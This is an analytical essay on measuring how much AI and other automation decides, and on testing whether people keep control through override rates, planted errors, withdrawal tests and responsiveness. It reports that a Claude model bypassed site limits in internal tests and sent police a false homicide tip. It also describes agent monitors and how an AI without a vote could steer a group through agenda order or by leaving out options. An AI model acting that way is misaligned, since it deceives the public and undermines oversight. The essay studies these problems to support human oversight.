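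Many decisions are also missing. In its summary report, YouTube lists 30 million actions taken on its own initiative against users' content for breaking its terms, but the database contains only 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions but filed no statements for them. Other statements arrive late. On half of the days when X filed any, the average delay was about a month or more. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days.

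The database is therefore good evidence that machines make millions of moderation decisions a day, but it does not reliably show small changes in the share of decisions they make. If Facebook and Instagram relabelled all their decisions as fully automated, the automated share for the whole database would rise by about six percentage points, even if neither platform changed how it moderates.

### Trading and credit

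Securities trading produces even more machine decisions than content moderation, and most of them are made faster than a person could make them. EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. For each transaction, an investment firm must tell regulators which person or algorithm in the firm made the investment decision and which was responsible for carrying it out.

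When a fund manager decides to buy a million shares, a program may split the purchase into thousands of small orders and decide when to buy each batch and at what price. These decisions may save the fund some money, but the manager's choice of company usually matters much more to the people whose savings are in the fund.

The number of orders a trading system sends can far exceed the number of choices behind them. On 1 August 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital was trying to fill 212 customer orders when its software sent more than 4 million orders into the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The cause was old code, left on one of the firm's servers, that would not count as AI today.

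A 2014 count by the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's market regulator, shows how much the choice of unit matters. It covered high-frequency trading, a very fast kind of algorithmic trading, in European shares in May 2013. The broader of its two methods identified high-frequency traders by how quickly they changed or cancelled orders, and the narrower one included only firms whose main business was high-frequency trading.

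| Unit | High-frequency share, broader method | High-frequency share, narrower method |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 76% | 58% |
| Trades | 49% | 30% |
| Value traded | 43% | 24% |

High-frequency traders placed most of the orders but accounted for less than half of the value traded. These figures are too old to describe today's markets, but the same gap will appear wherever machines place many small orders and cancel most of them. Trades fit the definition of a decision better than orders do, because a cancelled order usually affects no one.

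Upstart, a US company that arranges loans using its own statistical models, reported that more than 90% of its loans in 2025 involved no human work on its side from the first rate request to the payout. This percentage covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show whether software or people made most of the refusals.

None of these figures is an AI share, because "automated" covers very different kinds of software.

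| Field | Fixed rule | Older statistical model | Current AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | Remove exact copies of a banned image | Remove posts that resemble earlier violations | Have a language model compare a post with the written policy |
| Trading | Sell if the price falls below 90 dollars | Predict the next price change from waiting orders | Have a language model read a company's results and place an order |
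| Credit | Refuse applicants under 18 | Estimate the risk of default from past payments | Have a language model read bank statements and recommend a decision |

A single application may go through all three. We could separate them by recording which kind of software settled each case. Suppose that, out of 1,000 loan applications, a fixed rule settles 200, a credit score 700, a language model 60 and an employee 40. Machines made 96% of the decisions, but current AI made only 6%. The EU's moderation database has no field for this, so nobody can tell from its 43% figure how many decisions a modern AI model made.

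### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The EU's main privacy law includes a test of whether a machine made a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan is significant enough to qualify, but blocking an advertising email almost certainly is not.

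The three exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", a company could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled on a related case in which the software and the employee belonged to different companies. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined the method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that lenders made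 the decisions.

The court disagreed and ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

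The ruling treats the score as a decision, made one step before the lender's refusal. This complicates a count that records decisions where they take effect, because counting both the score and the refusal would count one event twice. It is better to count only the refusal and note that the lender relied strongly on a score.

The effect on the automated share can be very large. Suppose bank employees sign 1,000 loan decisions and follow the score in 980 of them. Machines made none of these decisions if we count by signature, but may have made nearly all of them under the court's approach. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and agreement alone doesn't prove reliance. Employees who studied every file might agree with a good score just as often. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the employees would have decided if the score had been different.

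### A billion agent decisions

Anthropic has published some of the few figures on how many decisions AI agents make. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. It analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked about 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000.

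A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week for further automated review, and sends about 50 of the most serious cases to people. August has about 4.4 weeks, so at that rate people received around 220 cases:

1 billion decisions ÷ 220 cases = about 4.5 million decisions per case

People may have examined a larger share than one decision in 4.5 million, because each case they examined may include a long series of decisions, perhaps by several agents. If each case contained 1,000 decisions, people would have examined 220,000 of them, or about one in 4,500. The 50 weekly cases also leave out the agents' work that employees see when they use it in their own jobs.

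It is also unclear what Anthropic counts as a decision. One billion decisions among 30,000 agents running all month is about 45 per agent per hour, or one every 80 seconds. Many are probably routine steps, such as opening a file or running a test, that change nothing for anyone and so would not count under the definition used here.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. Business Today reports that the later review flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. If those flagged transcripts number 100,000 a week, Anthropic's agents produced 220 to 440 million transcripts in August, with an average of only two to five decisions each, which seems very few for a record of an agent's work. A transcript may cover only a short piece of a session, or the two systems may cover different sets of agents. Another company could report a ratio ten times higher or lower by dividing its logs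 differently.

### Weighting decisions by what is at stake

A simple count of decisions gives the same weight to renaming a file as to choosing which product to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, finds that people typically make most of the planning decisions (what to do) while Claude makes most of the execution decisions (how to do it). Whether the person or Claude decides more therefore depends on how much weight planning decisions get relative to execution decisions.

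Suppose a session has 5 planning decisions, of which the person makes 4, and 95 execution decisions, of which Claude makes 90. Claude makes 91% of the decisions by count. If each planning decision has the weight of 50 execution decisions, Claude's share is

(1 × 50 + 90) ÷ (5 × 50 + 95) = 41%

The two are equal when a planning decision is given about 28 times the weight of an execution decision. The log doesn't show whether the right weight is higher or lower.

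In principle, the stake in a decision is how much better or worse off people would be if it had gone the other way. As with the insurance claims, the money involved is often a poor guide to this. Software cannot always identify serious actions, either. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide by filling in a web form on 18 July, and that Anthropic did not discover this until 28 September.

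Weights can also go out of date. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that, although its agents rarely misbehave, a single decision could have greater consequences as more of the work is automated. An agent's choice of test data matters more when other agents build on the result before anyone looks at it.

Small decisions are especially hard to weight because their effects depend on one another. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 50 of its 1,000 applicants. If employees make these mistakes at random, the 50 people are scattered across a city and most can try another lender. If a model makes them, all 50 may live on the same few streets, and nobody there can borrow if other lenders use the same model. Adding up the stakes one loan at a time would miss this difference, because the number of mistakes and the money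 involved are the same in both cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how one mistake can affect many decisions. From 2015, the government looked for welfare overpayments by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, so people who had worked for only part of the year could appear to have earned money while they were claiming benefits. In 2020, the government agreed to refund 721 million Australian dollars on about 470,000 debts, or about 1,500 dollars each.

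Many of these debts would have looked too small on their own to deserve a senior official's time, but they all depended on officials' choice to average people's income. Computers did most of the calculating, using a fixed rule with no AI in it. A count of debts would therefore show nearly all the decisions as automated and omit the officials' choice, which a count of rules would include.

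## What a share of the work says about who decides

The officials behind Robodebt did almost none of the calculations, but they chose the rule that produced every debt. AI could similarly do most of the work in an office while people still decide what happens there. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point against many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment. People who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters, and many will be glad of the help.

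### More AI work and more human power

Benjamin Boudreaux studies how people could lose their agency to AI, but he told RAND that his own agency has in many ways grown, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. Suppose someone wants ten programs and could write two without AI but can get eight with it. AI's share of their code rises from zero to nearly 100%, while the number of programs they can get quadruples.

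AI researchers have defined power roughly as how well someone could do on average across many possible goals. The LessWrong post suggests trying such definitions but points out that power also depends on being able to predict what a system will do. Someone with a remote control for the universe could in principle achieve anything, but would have little power without knowing what the buttons do. In this sense, an artist who can paint the picture they have in mind has more power than one who types prompts and picks the best result.

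Owners and politicians have always relied on other people's work. An owner who works the same hours as each of their firm's 500 employees does 0.2% of the firm's work. A government minister may spend an hour on a policy that took officials a year to prepare. The owner can still close the firm and the minister can still reject the policy, mainly because they can replace their staff and get advice elsewhere.

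These powers can fade. In Wilbin's podcast, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, points out that English landowners had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

The LessWrong post suggests asking people whether AI has given them more or less power, but they may not notice a loss straight away. Anthropic's research on potentially disempowering conversations found that users tend to view them favourably at the time, but rate them poorly when they seem to have acted on what the AI told them.

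### The argument from lost leverage

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to care about the amount of work people do, even if AI obeys them. In outline, their argument is:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labour, cooperation and judgment, which limits how badly they can treat people.
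3. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less. Strikes cost employers less, and people who earn less have less influence as customers.
4. Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI makes them better at it.
5. Trouble spreads from one institution to another, for example when companies use their profits to lobby against regulation.
6. People could eventually become unable to influence outcomes, or even to meet their basic needs.

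None of these steps requires an AI to disobey anyone. Even totalitarian states have needed human police and soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Replacing them with AI that follows every order would remove the protection that possible refusal provides.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work, so a general strike threatens most of its budget. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike threatens at most 10%. Everyone still has a vote, but the government loses much less by ignoring them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

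The argument depends mostly on two premises. The first is that institutions have served people largely because the institutions needed them. The second is that votes, laws and property rights would not protect people once institutions no longer needed them. If those protections held, humanity could do none of the work and still be in charge, like the owner of the firm.

Some critics point out that retired people live on savings, investments and pensions without working, and that the law protects them even though everyone else together is far stronger. But retired people live in countries whose governments still need workers, so their security doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work were needed. People's property might also matter less over time. If people and AI companies start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 3% a year while the companies' wealth grows by 10%, people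 will own about 12% of the total after 30 years. People might own the companies too, but probably only a few people would own large shares.

Others doubt that institutions serve most people as well as the argument assumes. In a 2014 study of 1,779 US policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If they are right, doing most of the country's work has given people less influence than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but people could still lose the influence they have.

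Power could also pass to the few people who command the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument useful for thinking about how power concentrates. It also accepts that societies have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that AI labour would remove this constraint. If a few people took control, humans would still make all the important decisions, so a measure that only distinguished humans from AI would not show the change.

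In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the claim that AI gains power from the claim that people lose it, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. People need not lose power whenever AI gains it. The person who can now get eight programs instead of two has gained power by using a more capable AI.

Even if the argument from lost leverage is correct, AI's share of hours is a poor measure of leverage. Leverage depends on how much an institution would lose without its people and how quickly it could replace them. In the claims office where AI reads the files and employees interview the customers, AI does half of the work, but the office can't settle any claims without the interviewers. If another company began selling an AI that interviewed customers equally well, the interviewers would lose bargaining power even before the office bought it,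 because AI's capacity would have grown although its activity in the office hadn't.

### Formal and real authority

An employee can lose control of decisions without losing the right to make them. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. Real authority depends on who has the information.

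In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose a project. Each can work to learn what the projects are worth. Some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. A boss who knows nothing therefore does best to accept an informed subordinate's proposal, if their interests are reasonably similar. The boss keeps formal authority throughout, but the subordinate has real authority whenever only the subordinate is informed.

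The boss's expected gain is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − cost of E

Here E is the probability that the boss becomes informed, e is the probability that the subordinate does, B is what the right project is worth to the boss, and α is the probability that the subordinate's choice is also right for the boss. Raising E gains the boss (1 − eα) × B per unit. This gain shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or more likely to choose what the boss would want, so the boss checks less.

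The same reasoning predicts that people will rubber-stamp a reliable AI's recommendations. Suppose an AI makes a recommendation on every insurance claim, and an employee has to approve it. A right decision is worth 100 dollars, and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the employee checks a fraction E of the claims, checking costs an average of 50 × E² dollars per claim, because each additional check is harder to fit into the day.

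| How often the AI's recommendation is right | Fraction of files worth checking | Decisions the AI effectively makes | Average value per file, after the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 62.50 dollars |
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 82 dollars |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 95 dollars |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 99 dollars |

As the AI improves, the employee gets better results but loses real authority. So an AI that usually does what people want may gain more real authority than one that often fails them. An employee who signs nearly everything without checking it is not necessarily lazy.

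The employee may not notice if the AI gets worse. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. An employee who knew this would check 20% of the files. One who still checks 5% will see about five files in every hundred and find one mistake on average, which could easily be bad luck. Meanwhile, the average value per file falls from $95 to $81. Experiments that insert deliberate errors could show how often real reviewers miss such a change.

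Aghion and Tirole were writing about people, who want things for themselves, but an AI can have real authority in their sense without wanting anything. If a fraud program flags every claim from one postcode as suspicious and employees accept the flags, the program effectively decides those claims. If its designers intended this, they hold much of the power. If the program picked up the pattern from old data, perhaps nobody chose the result.

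SCHUFA's credit scores fit the distinction. The lender had formal authority to grant a loan, but a low score almost always led to a refusal. To keep some real authority, a person needs information that doesn't come from the AI. Boudreaux tries to do this by writing down his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

### Decisive coalitions

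Boards, parliaments and committees decide as groups, so AI could gain influence over them without replacing or persuading everyone. To track this influence, Moon and Boudreaux use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A *decisive coalition* is a group of decision-makers large enough to settle the outcome whatever the others want. It is *minimal* if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members form a minimal decisive coalition.

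Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, a five-member board that decides by majority has ten minimal decisive coalitions of three members each. The table shows how their composition changes as AI systems replace people on the board.

| AI members | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
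|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each replacement raises AI's share of the seats by 20 percentage points, but the effect on the coalitions is uneven. The first removes six of the ten ways people could settle a question by themselves. With two AI members, people can still outvote the AI, but only if all three agree. The minimal coalitions stay the same size throughout, so one also has to know who is in them.

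Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Their second route is human disenfranchisement, in which people lose their place in decisions without any AI getting a vote. If the board dismissed two of its five human members and had software handle their responsibilities, two of the remaining three could decide whatever still came to a vote. The third route is agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people choose from.

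The Shapley value, which can divide credit for joint work, can also measure voting power. On a three-member committee that decides by majority vote, the second member to join a coalition always turns it from losing to winning. If one member is an AI, it comes second in a third of the possible joining orders, so it has a third of the voting power.

Now suppose that all three members are people, and an AI without a vote drafts every paper they read. The AI never turns a losing coalition into a winning one, so its voting power is zero. It may still have done 95% of the work. If the members know only what is in its papers, it also has most of the real authority.

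Voting power can be a misleading measure even when AI has a vote. The calculation treats every order of the members as equally likely, but if the two people on the committee always disagree, an AI member decides every question. Copies of a model may also vote alike. Two AI members on the board of five would have a combined Shapley value of 40% if they voted independently, but 50% if they always voted together.

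Moon and Boudreaux identify an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. If that coalition consisted of AI systems, people could no longer settle anything. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover their power: the AI systems would have to agree to give it back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be complicated and expensive.

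A single minimal coalition can be harmless. A jury that must be unanimous, for example, has only one, which includes every juror. The end state is worrying only if the coalition leaves people out.

Gafni (2025) studied groups that can use their voting rule to vote on replacing that rule. In one version of the model, where voters' preferences are independent and not biased towards any option, dictatorship, where a single member decides everything, is the only rule that a group can never vote to replace. This supports Boudreaux's first reason, since an AI with that much power would have to choose to give it up. It doesn't show that groups tend to become dictatorships.

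Decisive coalitions also appear in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (Eastaugh, 2023) analyses using mathematical logic. Suppose a finite group wants a rule that ranks three or more options consistently, whatever its members prefer. The rule must respect unanimous preferences and compare any two options only by how members rank those two. Arrow proved that any such rule makes one member a dictator. Majority voting avoids a dictator but can rank options inconsistently, which an AI that sets the agenda can exploit.

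### Control without a vote

Three people have to choose between A, B and C by majority vote. Ana prefers A to B and B to C. Ben prefers B to C and C to A. Chloe prefers C to A and A to B. Ana and Chloe would vote for A over B, Ana and Ben for B over C, and Ben and Chloe for C over A. Each option loses to one of the others, so the group has no consistent ranking.

An AI without a vote schedules the meeting. It puts two options to a vote and then puts the winner against the remaining one.

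| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |
| A against B | A | A against C | C |

The AI can get any result by saving the option it wants for the final vote. Nobody has lied to the members or stopped them from voting, and every decisive coalition still contains only people.

The members could try to outwit the AI by thinking ahead. If the first vote is between B and C, they can see that C would beat A in the final but B would lose, so choosing B means getting A. Ben and Chloe prefer C to A, so they vote for C in the first round and C wins. But the AI can anticipate this and still get any result, although each result now requires a different order than before.

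Changing the order only works when preferences form a cycle like this. If three people were each equally likely to hold any of the six rankings of three options, their preferences would form a cycle about 6% of the time (12 of 216 combinations). Cycles are much more common when people divide money, because a majority can usually do better by taking from someone else.

An AI can also change the outcome by leaving out an option, even when preferences aren't cyclic. If all three members rank A first and C second, and the AI proposes only B and C, the group will choose C. Members who know about A can bring it up, so this works best when they depend on the AI to find the options. An AI can influence the result through the agenda without bad intentions. If it took the options in alphabetical order, it would start with A against B, and with the cyclic preferences above, C would then win because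 of its place in the alphabet.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions, such as those about military force and critical infrastructure. Such minimums would stop AI from gaining a majority of votes, but they would not have helped Ana, Ben and Chloe, who already had all the votes. Moon and Boudreaux are therefore right to also recommend measuring whether AI shapes the options. Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

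### When the share is evidence about control

AI's share of the work is evidence about control when the work is finding the facts or choosing which options to consider, and the people who decide have no other good way to get them. Suppose AI does 90% of the work in two city planning departments, measured in hours. In one, officials visit the sites, talk to residents and decide what to allow, and AI then writes the permits and letters. In the other, AI assesses the sites and summarises residents' objections, and officials read a one-page recommendation. The 90% share is little evidence about control in the first city, but in the second it suggests that AI has a lot of real authority, especially if the officials rarely look at anything else.

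A small share can matter just as much, as with the program that picks five of 200 job applicants before the manager reads anything.

AI's share of an institution's work is evidence that people have lost leverage if the institution could carry on without them. A department whose officials do 10% of the work still depends on them if nobody else can do that 10%. If AI could take over their work next week, the officials have little leverage, and they would have little more if they did half of the work and AI could take over that half just as quickly.

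A high share can also become more worrying the longer it lasts, because people who stop doing a kind of work may lose the ability to judge it. In a model from MIT, AI agents give people such good information that they make less effort to learn for themselves, which gradually erodes the knowledge they share. Modestly accurate AI can leave people in the model better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. Skills could even decline before AI's share rises, since Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in abilities that they think AI will soon replace. If the second city's officials have not assessed a site themselves for ten years, they may no longer know when to reject the AI's recommendation, even if they still have the right to.

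## Testing whether people still control the outcome

The officials in the second city can still reject the AI's recommendations, and a few tests could show whether they would do so when it mattered. The city could count how often they overturn recommendations, or plant mistakes in some and see who notices. It could also stop using the AI for a while, or change its planning goals and see whether the permits change too.

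### Override rates

Boudreaux suggests tracking the *override rate*, which is how often people reject or change what an AI system proposes. It is easy to measure because software usually records both the AI's proposal and the final decision.

In Epoch AI's July 2026 survey, US workers used 66% of AI outputs with at most minor edits, including 6% that they didn't change at all. They made larger revisions to 27%, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

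How much a person edits an AI's work doesn't show whether they overrode its recommendation. A manager might rewrite every sentence of an AI's memo and keep its recommendation, or change only one word, from "approve" to "refuse". In the survey, the first would count as heavy revision and the second as a minor edit. Epoch AI also warns that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure output quality.

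The rate is hard to interpret even when the AI only recommends yes or no. Suppose two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations a month and override 200 of them, or 2%. One may have a good AI and careful reviewers, and the other a bad AI and reviewers who hardly look. Both are possible because

override rate = (AI's error rate × fraction of errors caught) + (AI's accuracy × fraction of correct proposals rejected)

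Either a low error rate or a low catch rate makes the first term small. The second term covers overrides that make things worse, and these may be common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public made an identification, then saw an AI's recommendation. When the AI contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. An office that ordered its reviewers to override 10% of recommendations might therefore increase mistakes without increasing control.

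No override rate is good in itself, but it is more reassuring if the rate rises when the AI gets worse. Suppose the AI's accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and the employee who checks 5% of the files catches every error in them. Overrides then rise from 0.25% to 1% of all files. One employee could easily miss that, but an office with 10,000 files a month would see overrides rise from 25 to 100. A sudden rise is a useful warning about the AI, even if the rate is weak evidence about the reviewers.

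### Planted errors

A *seeded-error test* can distinguish the two offices. A tester inserts AI outputs with known faults into the reviewers' normal work, without telling them which ones, and counts how many they catch. The tester should also record how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The tester has to remove any planted errors that get through before they affect a customer.

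Suppose each office plants 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 in the first office and 10 in the second. If the reviewers catch real errors at the same rates and never reject a correct recommendation, we can work out how many errors the AI made and how many got through.

| Per month | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| Planted errors caught | 90% | 10% |
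| Real errors by the AI | 222 | 2,000 |
| Real errors that get through | 22 | 1,800 |

The two offices have the same override rate, but the second lets through about 80 times as many errors. Even 20 planted errors would be enough to tell the offices apart, but not to measure either office's catch rate precisely. If reviewers caught 18 of 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%.

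Experiments show that even trained people can miss many of an AI's errors. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These gaps include both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

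A 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoids this problem by having nine readers check the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. With so few readers, the difference between the groups may be due to one or two people.

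*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and how large it looks depends on what researchers divide by. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, and then saw an AI's advice. They switched sides in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches were from a correct judgment to a wrong one. The study divides the 38 by all 560 assessments and reports an automation bias rate of 7%. In some of those assessments the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among assessments where it was wrong must be higher. As a share of the 67 switches, the 38 come to 57%.

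The design of the review process also affects how many AI errors people catch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. An office where approval takes one click and rejection takes a written explanation should therefore expect a lower catch rate, even if its reviewers are good.

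Results from paid volunteers may not apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used workers from an online marketplace, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four studies that found no bias all had experts do tasks in their own field. Three of the nine studies that found bias also used experts on realistic tasks, but the evidence of bias in those three was much weaker. Offices should therefore test their own reviewers on their own work.

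They should also test how the reviewers respond to wrong advice from a colleague. *Source-Dependent Deference* describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. If employees used to catch 15% of a junior colleague's mistakes and now catch 10% of the AI's, most of the problem existed before the AI.

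A high catch rate can be misleading if the planted errors are too obvious or too common. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who see a mistake in every third file may become much more alert than those who see one in fifty. Testers also tend to plant wrong statements because they are easier to create than omissions. A harder test is to remove a fact from the AI's summary, such as a customer's earlier complaint, and see whether the reviewer finds it in the file.

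One reply to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, the post that proposed these tests, argues that the tests would probably catch many failures of oversight, but would focus on the faults testers expect and leave out institutional reasons for not acting. People may recognise a problem and do nothing because they fear liability, or their organisation may respond too slowly. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Allan Tucker on one such reason. An expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer.

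An office can partly answer this objection by following each planted error until someone stops it. If reviewers flag 90 of 100 wrong payments, but managers act on the flags in time to stop only 30, the reviewers' catch rate is 90% and the office's is 30%. It helps to score judgments and actions separately, as *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* does for trainee radiologists. A trainee may rate an image correctly despite the AI's wrong rating, but still recommend the wrong treatment plan that the AI suggested.

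### Taking the AI away

A withdrawal test measures what people can do without the AI. It can compare their results with their own from before they had the AI, or with those of similar people who never used it. The result is good if they still do the work about as well, and fast enough to keep the organisation running. They may manage only one of these. For example, the people in the imaginary claims office might judge small claims perfectly but need 900 extra hours a month to settle the ones the AI handles.

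*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this kind, carried out in four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

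Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopy patients. After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall.

The AI may not be the cause either, because other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that tired or hurried doctors may have found less. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience would lose a skill in three months,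 and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

The detection rate with AI in the later period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although not significantly so in statistical terms. Perhaps the AI made up for part of what the doctors had lost, or perhaps the workload or a change in patients reduced detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall. But they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers an important gap. Detection also fell most at the two clinics that started with the highest rates. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones.

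A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after it was taken away. The rate for the seven inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors had done the examinations.

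The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

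Withdrawal tests can also miss skills that people never learned. Suppose eight of an office's ten employees trained before the AI arrived and judge 90% of claims correctly without it, while the two newest judge only 40% correctly. The average is 80%, which hides the newest employees' low score. If turnover leaves only two employees who trained before the AI and eight who didn't, the average will fall to 50%, although nobody has forgotten anything. Reporting results by when people joined would reveal the gap early.

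A bad result doesn't always mean that people have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person can still choose where to go. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to judge the AI's advice, as the city officials do.

### Changing what people want

The fourth test is the closest to the question of control. It changes what people want and measures whether the outcome follows:

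responsiveness = actual change in the outcome ÷ intended change

Suppose the second city's council decides to care more about housing and less about parking. The planning department approves 40% of applications for buildings with few parking spaces, and the council wants it to approve 70%. If approvals rise to 67%, they have risen by 27 of the intended 30 percentage points, so responsiveness is 90%. If they rise only to 43%, responsiveness is 10%. The department should judge the same set of test applications before and after the council's decision, because otherwise a change in what people apply for could look like a change in how the department decides.

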